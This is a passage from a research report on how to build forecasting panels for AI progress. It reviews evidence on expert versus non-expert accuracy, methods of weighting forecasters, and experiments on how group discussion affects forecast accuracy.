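Cooke's crowds consist entirely of experts, however, so the paper does not test whether outsiders help. It is mainly evidence against averaging experts' medians. Cooke measures each error as a proportion of the true value, and a few forecasts missed by many orders of magnitude. In the 49 earlier studies, the average of the medians had a mean error of 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times for performance-weighted ones. One extreme guess can distort a mean this much, but most AI panels report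 medians instead, and a probability cannot be off by more than 100 percentage points.

### Specialist knowledge and AI

Cooke's weights distinguish good experts from bad ones, but the case for an expert-only panel also requires evidence that experts outperform non-experts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which teachers and students at a training institution answered technical questions. The teachers scored significantly higher on both calibration and informativeness.

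Machine learning may reward specialist knowledge more than most subjects do. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (forum users technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of such comparisons for the consultancy Arb Research, made this argument. It suggested that organisers might recruit machine-learning professionals who are keen on forecasting instead of generalist forecasters. Forecasters have to understand scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, before they can say what those laws imply. Arb also thought it unclear whether generalists outperform experts, and hoped that researchers would be less averse to forecasting projects if their peers took part. Organisers would still select the professionals by accuracy. Arb gave the view a probability of only 40%, and the review took one person about two weeks.

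The argument for choosing experts is stronger for near-term questions than for long-term ones. A researcher who knows which training methods the laboratories are trying has an obvious advantage in predicting next year's AI test scores. It is less clear how much this knowledge helps her predict what AI will be able to do in 2050, when the methods may be quite different.

Testing experts does not solve the problem of shared training either, and Cooke notes that the scientists on his panels have similar training. In his 40 panels, the true values tended to fall in similar parts of different experts' distributions, with an average correlation of 0.39. His weights do not account for this, so two experts who make identical mistakes can both get a high weight. If all the experts are too conservative about AI progress, calibration questions may reveal the problem, but the analyst will have no better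 experts to use instead.

In several of the comparisons that Arb reviewed, the experts also had goals besides accuracy. AI researchers may want to attract funding, reassure the public or warn it, and some own shares in AI companies. A calibration test discourages exaggeration on the questions it covers, but a researcher could answer candidly about next month's benchmark scores and still bias her AGI forecast, which nobody will be able to score for years.

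Experts also need feedback to become well calibrated. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, note that experts forecast rain in the near future very accurately, but that experts in general do not forecast well. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. AI researchers quickly learn whether their own experiments worked, but few keep score of their predictions about the field.

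Calibration questions could make up for some of this, and AI offers plenty because developers and evaluators keep publishing new test scores. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) advises analysts to ask about future events rather than past ones and to stay within the experts' field, and unpublished test scores meet both conditions. But a single strong model can raise scores on a dozen tests at once, and the statistical accuracy score treats each question as independent, so an expert who misjudged that model would look badly calibrated on all twelve. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for dependent questions.

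### Choosing forecasters by their record

IARPA wanted its tournament to measure general forecasting skill, with as little influence from specialist knowledge as possible. It therefore asked about very different subjects, from the gap between German and Spanish bond yields to the Syrian civil war and Arctic sea ice (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, *Bias, Information, Noise*, 2021). The Good Judgment Project gave forecasters a tutorial on the Brier score, let them update their answers, and tracked their accuracy. Each year, it offered the top 2%, called superforecasters, places in elite teams for the following year.

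Some people reach the top 2% by luck, and their scores are likely to get worse the next year. A paper by Mellers and colleagues, quoted in the discussion below the review by technicalities and colleagues, reports that superforecasters became more accurate instead. This is good evidence of skill, although working with other excellent forecasters probably also helped.

In 2014, Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed using a ranking of this kind to form a "select crowd", by taking an equally weighted average of only the top few judges' estimates. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, select crowds of five knowledgeable judges were very accurate in a wide range of settings. Soll told Duke Fuqua that the method is meant for choosing from 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people.

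Five people can be enough when forecasters' errors are correlated. In the formula for panel size above, if the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, averaging five people cuts the mean squared error to 60% of an individual's, and averaging a hundred cuts it only to about 50%. The top five therefore beat the whole hundred if their individual mean squared errors are more than about 16% lower than the hundred's average. If errors were independent, they would have to be 95% lower. People cite shared error as a reason to invite outsiders, but it is also a reason to rely on a small, accurate group.

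Studies of other forecasting tasks support selecting panel members. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* finds that in fantasy football, where participants pick real footballers and earn points when those footballers play well, one can identify in advance small crowds that beat the larger crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compares prediction markets with polls that ask forecasters for probabilities. It finds the two equally good at identifying elite forecasters and recommends small, select crowds.

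### Rewarding people for what they add

Budescu and Chen measure whether a forecaster improves the crowd's average forecast, which her own score does not show. They calculate the crowd's score on past events with and without her forecasts, and call the average difference her contribution. They give no weight to people with negative contributions and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

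Suppose three people forecast two events, both of which happen. In the table below, a positive contribution means that including the person lowers the group's mean Brier score.

| Forecaster | Event 1 | Event 2 | Own mean Brier score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.340 | 0.011 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 0.450 | −0.044 |
| C | 30% | 60% | 0.325 | 0.068 |

A and C are almost equally accurate, but C contributes six times as much because she was right about the event that the others misjudged. Differing from the others did not raise her contribution on event 1, where she was wrong and made the group's forecast worse.

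Budescu and Chen tried the method on 104 current events from a public forecasting website, using the 420 volunteers who had answered at least ten questions. They set the weights for each event from all the others. Converted to Brier scores, the results were:

| Method | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights (220 people) | 0.117 |
| Plain average of the same 220 people | 0.135 |
| Plain average of all 420 | 0.163 |
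| Top 220 by own past score, weighted by that score | 0.199 |
| All 420, weighted by own past score | 0.227 |

Contribution weights reduced the error by 28% compared with the plain average, and more than half of that gain came from excluding some people. When the weights were updated as questions resolved, they beat the plain average on 71 of 90 later events.

In the two bottom rows, weighting people by their own scores did worse than weighting everyone equally, which counts against selecting people by accuracy alone. One possible reason is that the volunteers chose which events to forecast, so someone who picked easy questions would have scored well without being especially skilled. A forecaster's contribution is measured against others who faced the same questions, which corrects for difficulty. LEAP gives its members a common set of questions, which should make their own scores more informative.

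In a second study, Budescu and Chen used forecasts of European inflation by professional economists. A plain average of the top contributors was most accurate with six people, and with fewer than three it was less accurate than the plain average of everyone. They chose six after seeing the results, so it may not be the best number elsewhere, but it is close to the five that Mannes and his co-authors recommend.

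### What makes superforecasters accurate

Satopää and colleagues developed a model that divides forecasting skill into bias, information and noise. They illustrate the three with someone who predicts whether two flips of a fair coin will both come up heads. If she knows nothing more, she should say 25%. If she sees the first flip, she should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, so her forecasts vary because she has information. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36% without seeing a flip, which is too high on average, so she is biased. If she mistakes an unrelated coin flip for the first one, her forecasts will also vary between 0% and 50%, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

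In the model, an event happens if a hidden variable *Z*\* is above zero. The forecaster doesn't see *Z*\*, but forms an impression *Z* from the evidence she has. Then

- bias = mean of *Z* − mean of *Z*\*
- information = covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*
- noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*

The model assumes that the forecaster is unaware of her own bias and noise, and so does not correct for them. Its scale for information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience.

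Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made 30 days before each question resolved. On 140 questions, superforecasters had a mean Brier score of 0.08, against 0.19 for people who worked alone and had no training. The model's estimates for the two groups were:

| Component | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
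| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 32% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 50% |

Half of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise, and the proportion was about the same when they were compared with trained ordinary teams. The researchers conclude that superforecasters owe their advantage more to discipline than to unusually perceptive readings of the news. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of selection, because the superforecasters also worked in elite teams.

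The finding matters for large panels because averaging also reduces noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues find in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. If forecasters' noise is mostly independent, averaging several hundred ordinary forecasters will remove most of it. Superforecasters should then have a smaller lead over that average than over its individual members. They would keep their advantages of lower bias and better information, which averaging does little to provide.

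### Being different or being accurate

Good Judgment Inc. recommends using both experts and superforecasters where possible. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, replied to Arb's review that "the Boolean is 'and' as much as possible to get the best results". He also complained that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it gains if clients add them to expert panels, but this does not make the advice wrong.

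Supporters of open mixing and supporters of selection can both endorse a panel of experts and superforecasters, but for different reasons. Page would value the superforecasters because they did not train as AI researchers and so might make different mistakes. Tetlock's approach would include them because they have been accurate, and would also include an AI researcher with an equally good record. In the earlier condition for a 50/50 average, Page's argument relies on a low *r* and Tetlock's on a low *k*.

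The two views conflict on whether to include the general public. If being different is enough, a few hundred members of the public could improve an expert panel even though most of them forecast poorly. The organiser should leave most of them out if members need to be accurate. Budescu and Chen's results support a position between these two, since their method rewards people who depart from the crowd and turn out to be right. An organiser can't identify those people by background alone, so she needs their forecasts on resolved questions before she can exclude anyone on this basis.

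The organiser also has to decide which questions to test panel members on. Cooke tests experts on questions from their own field, so his method does not require accuracy to carry over from one subject to another. Tetlock's superforecasters earned their places mainly by forecasting geopolitics, so an organiser who invites them to predict AI progress is assuming that their accuracy will carry over.

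The evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over between domains is mixed. Budescu and Chen found that people who improved the group's forecasts in one domain tended to improve them in others, especially across military, policy and political questions. But when they updated the weights on new events separately for each domain, the weighted economic forecasts were worse than a plain average. Among the professional economists, 59% were either helpful on both inflation and growth or unhelpful on both, compared with the roughly 50% expected if skill at one were unrelated to skill at the other.

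Inflation and growth are closely related, and the same economists forecast both over the same nine-month horizon. If a good record on one is such a weak guide to accuracy on the other, a good record on elections or wars gives little reason to trust someone's forecasts of AI. The case for superforecasters is stronger, because they proved themselves on a much wider range of subjects. But all the questions that Satopää and colleagues analysed were open for 180 days or less and were about whether the status quo would change. A forecaster can do well on such questions by remembering that most things stay the same for a few months, but that habit could lead her to underestimate a technology that is improving quickly.

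## Comparisons of experts and non-experts outside AI

Adding non-experts improves an expert panel if they are accurate enough and their mistakes differ enough from the experts'. Researchers have compared experts with non-experts in geopolitics, disease forecasting and social science, but they have mostly compared individuals with individuals or one group's aggregate forecast with the other's. The most famous result, that amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, is much less impressive than it sounds.

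### Amateurs and intelligence analysts

The claim appeared in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius in November 2013. He reported that the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. AI Impacts quotes a different version, in which the Good Judgment Project as a whole beat a prediction market of professional analysts by "25 or 30 percent".

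People usually cite an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and colleagues. It covers 139 geopolitical questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment Inc., fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he cannot have relied on the full results.

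Goldstein and colleagues compared aggregate forecasts from the project's volunteers and from the analysts. The analysts used a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 for a $1 contract implies a 60% chance. The volunteers stated probabilities, which the project combined with a formula. The volunteers' aggregate had an average daily Brier score of 0.15 and the analysts' market scored 0.23, so the volunteers' error was 34.7% lower.

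The formula probably explains much of the gap. It weighted volunteers by their past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and extremised the combined forecast. The analysts' market made no such adjustments and seems to have had little trading. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the best polls, combined with the best aggregation methods, were often at least as accurate as prediction markets. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the formula after seeing how the project's methods had performed, although several others came within 2% of it.

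The project ran a prediction market for volunteers too, which allows a fairer comparison. The volunteers' market was about 10% more accurate than the analysts' market, and the difference was not statistically significant, according to IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for a US think tank. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did worse than the analysts, as technicalities and colleagues found in their review for Arb. (Two members of Arb wrote the IFP article, so it does not provide an independent check on the review.)

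| Volunteers' aggregate | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Weighted and extremised poll | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About 10% better, not significant |
| Plain average | Worse |

The choice of aggregation method therefore decided whether the amateurs came out well ahead, slightly ahead or behind.

The study also provides little evidence about superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc. confirmed to Arb in 2022 that no pool in the study consisted of superforecasters alone, and the volunteer pool contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues nevertheless cited the study in 2017 as showing that superforecasters beat the analysts by roughly 30%. The project ran a superforecaster market the year after the study, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that its accuracy did not differ significantly from that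 of the weighted poll. This suggests that a superforecaster market might also have beaten the analysts, but the two comparisons used different questions in different years, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the market and the poll were equally accurate.

The analysts may not have been domain experts on the questions they answered. Christian Ruhl pointed out in a comment on Arb's review that analysts tend to specialise, while the tournament's questions covered almost everything. For example, a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the rouble.

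Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the same analysts' prediction market with written intelligence reports in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They asked five analysts who had not worked on the reports to translate the reports' verbal judgments into probabilities, and concluded that the market was significantly more accurate. Mandel (2019) questioned this conclusion in a commentary titled *Too soon to tell*. The five analysts' translations had average Brier scores ranging from 0.145 to 0.362, and analysts who were more accurate in their own forecasts also produced more accurate translations. The reports' measured accuracy may therefore have depended largely on who translated them.

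Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that specialists predicted political events in their own regions little better than chance and no better than "dilettantes". Gavin Leech of Arb checked the book and found that the dilettantes were people with doctorates forecasting outside their own area, though many readers had taken them for well-read amateurs. He also found that undergraduates did far worse than the experts. The book's comparisons of individuals suggest that narrow specialisation adds little to a broader academic training. If that holds for AI, economists might be nearly as accurate as computer scientists on some questions, but the book gives no reason to expect the same of the general public.

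### Disease outbreaks

Arb considered the best available comparison to be one that found skilled forecasters and health professionals about equally accurate. It came from a tournament run by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Hypermind, a forecasting company. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) report in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* that 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases between January 2019 and March 2020. The median question stayed open for about a month. Public-health professionals made up 54% of the participants, people from other health fields 15%, and people who reported no health background 31%. Hypermind had also invited skilled forecasters from its prediction market, and 132 of them took part.

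This was a mixed panel as this report uses the term. The organisers gave more weight to people who updated their forecasts often and had good records, kept only the most recent 30% of forecasts, averaged them and extremised the result. The table gives Brier scores for the 54 questions that opened after the Hypermind forecasters joined. Most questions had more than two possible answers, so the scores are not comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.

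| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.465 |
| Median participant | 0.465 |
| Plain average of everyone | 0.331 |
| Plain average of the most recent 30% | 0.276 |
| Full method | 0.245 |

The median participant did no better than chance, but only six people beat the plain average and nobody beat the full method. Sell and colleagues do not report an aggregate of the health professionals' forecasts alone, so their results cannot show whether including outsiders helped.

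The final leaderboard does give a hint about which people were useful. The counts below follow from the figures that Sell and colleagues report.

| Background | Participants | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Health profession and Hypermind record | 11 | 2 |
| Hypermind record only | 121 | 3 |
| Health profession only | About 377 | 5 |
| Neither | About 53 | 0 |

The winner was one of the 11 people with both qualifications, and this group did much better than expected for its size. However, ten places are too few for firm conclusions, and the leaderboard rewarded early forecasting as well as accuracy.

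An unpublished extension of the study compared the two groups directly and found skilled forecasters about 3% more accurate. It is unclear what this figure compares, because Arb's review describes a crowd of forecasters against a crowd of experts, while IFP says the forecasters beat "the expert average". IFP also says the test covered 217 forecasting problems, but these were the possible answers to the original 61 questions, so they provided less independent evidence than 217 separate questions would have. The 3% figure comes from a talk by Hypermind, which has a commercial interest in skilled forecasters. On the other hand, the experts had volunteered for a forecasting tournament and may have been better at forecasting than most of their colleagues.

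If the two crowds were about equally accurate, a 50/50 average of their forecasts should have beaten the experts alone, unless the two crowds' errors were perfectly correlated. The extension apparently found that experts with forecasting experience did best.

The general public did much worse at forecasting COVID-19. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in the United Kingdom, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians. Everyone answered four questions about how the pandemic would stand at the end of the year, almost nine months later. Because some laypeople found the instructions hard to follow, the main comparison used the 524 who scored in the top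 quarter on a numeracy test.

The table shows the median answers. The last column, which Recchia and colleagues did not calculate, is the average of the experts' median and the numerate laypeople's median.

| Question | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople | 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 27,500 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 0.8 million | 0.25 million | 2.4 million |
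| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 19.75 |

The equal-weight mixture was worse than the experts alone on every question. On the first three, the laypeople erred in the same direction as the experts and by more, so giving them any weight would have made the forecast worse. On the last question, the errors went in opposite directions and could partly cancel, but the laypeople were so far off that equal weights still made the forecast worse. Giving them about 11% of the weight would have produced almost exactly the right answer, though nobody could have known that in April 2020.

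These are only four closely related questions, and three of the four outcomes are themselves estimates. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on the fatality rates because they had seen early published estimates. If so, an organiser could have removed some of the difference between experts and non-experts by sending everyone the same short briefing.

Both groups were overconfident. Participants gave ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so on average three of each person's four ranges should have contained it. The experts averaged 1.8 and the numerate laypeople 0.7. When the researchers combined the ranges into a probability distribution for each group, the experts' distribution scored better on all four questions. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a UK survey from March 2020, likewise found that healthcare workers predicted the pandemic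 better than other respondents, but both groups were inaccurate.

Practised amateurs are a harder test for experts. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran 13 surveys of infectious-disease modellers in the United States between February and May 2020 and gave every expert's probabilities equal weight. In a survey in early May, their project also collected predictions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Recchia and colleagues report both groups' forecasts of US deaths by the end of the year:

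| Group | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 256,000 | 118,000 to 1.2 million |
| Metaculus | 197,000 | 120,000 to 460,000 |

The eventual count was 379,705. The experts' median was closer to this than the Metaculus users' median, so an average of the two would have been less accurate than the experts' median alone. But the Metaculus users gave a much narrower interval that still contained the eventual count. On other COVID-19 questions, according to IFP, Metaculus users predicted cases and deaths by given dates more accurately than a panel of experts.

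The experts also had trouble over much shorter periods. In a mid-March 2020 survey, eighteen of them forecast the number of reported US cases a week later. Their combined 80% interval was about 7,000 to 24,000, and the actual number was 33,404. They underestimated a rapidly growing epidemic despite knowing how epidemics spread, perhaps because reported cases also depended on how quickly testing expanded.

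### Social science

Economists and psychologists might be expected to know how people respond to incentives. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested this by running an online experiment in which nearly 10,000 people did the same simple task under 18 different conditions. Some conditions varied the pay, while others used psychological motivators such as comparison with other workers. Forecasters saw the results of three conditions and then predicted how much effort people had made in the other 15. The forecasters were:

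- 208 academic experts in economics and psychology
- 147 doctoral students in economics
- 158 undergraduates
- 160 business students on MBA courses
- 762 online workers from the same platform as the experiment

The average of the experts' forecasts missed by about 5% of the average score, compared with 8% for an individual expert, and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Individually, the doctoral students were at least as accurate as the experts. Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate, MBA students clearly less so, and online workers much less.

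When DellaVigna and Pope instead scored forecasters on how well they ordered the 15 conditions by effectiveness, undergraduates, MBA students and online workers did as well as the experts. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the experts' average forecast. With only 15 conditions to rank, that difference may well be luck. But the online workers clearly understood which incentives worked better, even though they misjudged how much effort people made overall.

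Averaging the online workers' figures with the experts' would have added some of the workers' error about overall effort to the combined forecast. An organiser could instead take the general level from the experts and use both groups to judge the order. In AI forecasting, experts could similarly estimate when a set of milestones will arrive, while a wider panel judges which will arrive first. This would be worth testing, but DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters predicted experiments with very similar designs, and AI milestones differ far more from each other.

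Higher academic standing did not predict greater accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and people with more citations did slightly worse, although the experts expected highly cited colleagues to be more accurate. Experts who had published on a particular motivator were no better at predicting its effect. LEAP recruited many of its computer scientists and economists partly by citations. This is a reasonable way to find people who know the field, but these results cast doubt on it as a way to find the field's best forecasters.

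A short test worked better. Non-experts who were 100 points more accurate on one condition were on average 30 points more accurate on the others, compared with only 9 points for experts. DellaVigna and Pope used such results, together with measures of effort and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students. On conditions not used in the selection, this group's individual members were 15% more accurate than the experts, and its average forecast had an even larger lead. DellaVigna and Pope could also find online workers who matched the experts. Their explanation is that non-experts vary more in ability, so an organiser gains more by testing them.

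The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, asked its members to forecast a year of monthly changes in measures such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than the aggregate forecast of a sample of the general public, or than simple statistical rules such as extending the past average. Because this compares typical expert forecasts with a public aggregate, which benefits from averaging, it does not show that an aggregate of the scientists' forecasts would have done equally badly. Scientists with expertise in the particular topic were more accurate than those without it.

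### Comparing a mixed panel with an expert-only panel

The main gap in the evidence is that none of these studies compares a mixed aggregate with an expert-only aggregate of the same size. The studies show that selected non-experts can match experts in some fields and that unselected members of the public sometimes do far worse. They do not report how closely the two groups' errors were correlated, which matters as much as each group's accuracy.

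*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two COVID-19 studies, one in Germany and Poland and one in the United Kingdom, that compared combined human forecasts with mathematical models. The humans tended to predict cases better than the models, but deaths worse than the models' combined forecast. Both results held when the researchers included only people who called themselves experts, though removing the non-experts could still have made the human forecast somewhat better or worse. The expert-only group was also smaller.

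Researchers could make the proper comparison without running a new tournament. With data from the disease tournament, for instance, they could repeatedly draw two random panels, one of 50 health professionals and one of 25 health professionals and 25 skilled forecasters, and score each panel's combined forecast on the same questions. They would need to combine the forecasts by the same method in both panels and set any weights using other questions. Comparing the average scores over many draws would separate the effect of adding different people from the effect of adding more people. Repeating this with panels of 10 or 100 would show whether outsiders matter more as panels grow, as the theory predicts.

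### When outsiders are likely to help

The non-experts who compete with experts seem to be those who have practised making forecasts that are scored. Hypermind's forecasters had spent years making predictions and finding out whether they were right, while Recchia's laypeople answered once and got no feedback. Sell and colleagues observed that participants did better on diseases with reliable, frequently updated official figures and plenty of media coverage. Such figures let people correct their forecasts, and they also give non-experts much of the information that experts have.

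Outsiders are at a disadvantage when important information is private. US intelligence agencies described the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as notable in early December 2021 and later as very high, but Metaculus users did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022. The invasion began later that month. AI company employees may have a similar advantage in predicting their employers' next models, though confidentiality may prevent them from using what they know.

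Secret information does not always improve forecasts. In Stastny and Lehner's study, reading the intelligence reports did not make analysts more accurate on average. Ruhl cites experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret. An AI researcher could likewise give too much weight to an impressive unpublished result from her own laboratory.

Differences in effort may explain some of the apparent differences in ability. The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers, and Goldstein and colleagues listed this as one possible reason the volunteers outperformed the analysts. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, online workers who spent longer on the survey made smaller errors, but the pattern was much weaker in the other groups. Paying people to take more time may therefore help a panel of the general public more than a panel of academics.

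Training experts to forecast could be an alternative to using mixed panels. Arb gave a 33% chance that domain knowledge, basic forecasting training and regular practice are enough to make someone as good as the best forecasters. In the disease tournament, people with both health expertise and a forecasting record did best, but they had chosen to take up forecasting and may have been unusually good at it from the start. An organiser with a fixed budget should compare the cost of recruiting superforecasters with that of training her existing experts.

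DellaVigna and Pope found that averaging five experts' forecasts was much more accurate than relying on one expert, so a very small panel can improve a lot by adding experts. But a larger crowd does not always make up for lower skill. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, crowds of elite forecasters beat crowds of less accurate forecasters three times their size, in both polls and prediction markets. Identifying the elite forecasters took several years, thousands of participants and hundreds of questions. A new AI panel will have far fewer resolved questions at first, so its organiser will probably have to recruit forecasters whose track records come from other subjects.

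## What experiments found about groups that discuss their forecasts

The organiser of a mixed panel can combine its members' forecasts without any contact between them, as LEAP does, or let them discuss their forecasts first, as the XPT did. Discussion can spread a fact that only one member knows. Suppose nine of ten panellists give a 30% chance that an AI system will pass some test this year, and the tenth says 95% because she has seen an unpublished result. The mean is 36.5% and the median is 30%, so combining the forecasts loses most of her information. If she tells the others and they believe her, all ten may say 95%.

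*You All Need to Hear This* (2026), a theoretical paper on groups that deliberate before deciding, describes deliberation as a way to pool evidence scattered across people and institutions. It also notes that real discussions have amplified biases and steered groups away from the truth. People can pick up each other's mistakes as easily as facts. Non-experts improve a panel's average forecast when their errors differ from the experts', but this benefit disappears if they defer to the experts before anyone records a forecast.

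### Seeing other people's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on how contact between group members can make their estimates worse. The experiment tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates on another two, and nothing on the other two. They earned money for estimates within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones.

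When students saw other people's estimates, their answers became much less spread out, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The students still became more confident. The true value also ended up further from the middle of the group's estimates, and sometimes outside their range.

Suppose four people predict that a milestone will arrive in 2, 6, 10 and 14 years, and it arrives in 10. Their mean forecast is 8. After seeing each other's forecasts, they revise them to 7, 8, 8 and 9, which leaves the mean at 8. The average individual squared error falls from 24 to 4.5, but the squared error of the mean stays at 4. By the diversity identity, when the variance of the forecasts falls and the squared error of their mean stays the same, the average individual squared error falls by the same amount as the variance. Farrell (2011) reanalyzed the Zurich data and found that the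 students did become more accurate individually.

An organiser who publishes only the mean loses nothing in this example. But someone who sees four forecasts between 7 and 9 years will probably think the date is fairly certain, even though the whole range is wrong. The spread of forecasts after discussion is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty.

The Zurich results also depend on which average one uses. The students' arithmetic mean for the number of murders was 838 because a few of them guessed far too high. The geometric mean was 174, and the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean but gave them the arithmetic mean as feedback. They suggest that this inflated figure pulled the typical low guess up towards the truth, which could explain a slight improvement in that condition. A few very high answers can also inflate the mean forecast of years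 until AGI, so the average an organiser chooses to show forecasters will influence how they revise their answers.

### Equal and unequal influence

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, obtained a more favourable result with larger groups. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar. Most worked in networks of 40 and answered three times. Between rounds, they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. Everyone had the same number of connections in half of the networks, while in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. A control group of 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

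In the equal networks, the spread fell by 43%, as in Zurich, but the error of the mean also fell by 10% and the error of the median by 12%. The control group's mean and median did not improve significantly. The experiment is included in Joshua Becker's dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), which argues that the Zurich study had too few participants to detect such an improvement.

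The researchers explain the improvement with a model by DeGroot (1974), in which people revise their forecasts by the rule

new forecast = *α* × own forecast + (1 − *α*) × average of the others' forecasts

Here *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person puts on her own opinion. If everyone sees everyone else's forecasts and the group keeps revising, it converges on a weighted average of the original forecasts. Each person's weight in that average is proportional to 1/(1 − *α*), so those who hold most firmly to their own opinions have the most influence.

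In an invented example, a milestone will arrive in 10 years. An expert predicts 9 years, and two generalists predict 4 and 5. A stubborn member has an *α* of 0.8, and everyone else has 0.5.

| Stubborn member | Consensus | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 years | 16 |
| The expert, who said 9 | 7 years | 9 |
| The generalist who said 4 | 5.3 years | 21.8 |

In the experiment, people whose initial estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less. The correlation between initial error and revision size was 0.41. Accurate people also tended to start closer to their neighbours' average, which gave them less reason to revise, but the correlation was still 0.25 after the researchers controlled for this.

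In networks where one person had most of the connections, the group's accuracy depended on that person's estimate. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the estimate pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Overall, these networks did not reliably improve. The same could happen on an AI panel if everyone reads one famous researcher's forecast before revising their own.

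### Talking and exchanging numbers

The participants in both experiments saw only numbers, while panel members usually talk. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) compared discussion with the exchange of numbers, using 4,000 online workers in groups of 20. Each group answered one of ten questions. Half of the groups had three minutes to discuss their question in a chatroom. In the other half, members saw each other's estimates and revised their own several times.

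The mean estimate became more accurate in 54% of the chat groups and 45% of the groups that exchanged numbers, and neither figure differs significantly from 50%. Chat improved the mean in 69% of cases when most of the group's initial estimates were on the same side of the mean as the true answer, but in only 40% when most were on the other side. A reanalysis of an earlier chat experiment gave similar figures of 66% and 36%. The effect of exchanging numbers depended much less on the initial estimates, although the direct comparison between the two formats was not statistically clear in the new experiment.

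The researchers think that informal discussion gives a few people most of the influence. Groups were more likely to improve when the most talkative person's initial estimate was on the same side of the mean as the true answer. But talkative people were no more accurate than quiet ones. The correlation between talkativeness and accuracy was −0.01 in the older data and 0.05 in the new data. If the person who dominates a discussion is effectively a random member, that person will probably hold the majority's view, and the group will move in that direction whether or not the majority is right.

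This is a problem for mixed panels that include non-experts to correct the experts. Take the earlier panel in which three experts predict 6, 7 and 8 years, two non-experts predict 5 and 14, and the milestone arrives in 10. The mean is 8, which is too low, and only the person who said 14 gave a higher number. Without discussion, her forecast improves the average. In a discussion, the others may well persuade her to lower it, which would undo the improvement. She could also persuade them, especially if she has a good argument, but the result would then depend on how well she debates.

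### Averaging the conclusions of small groups

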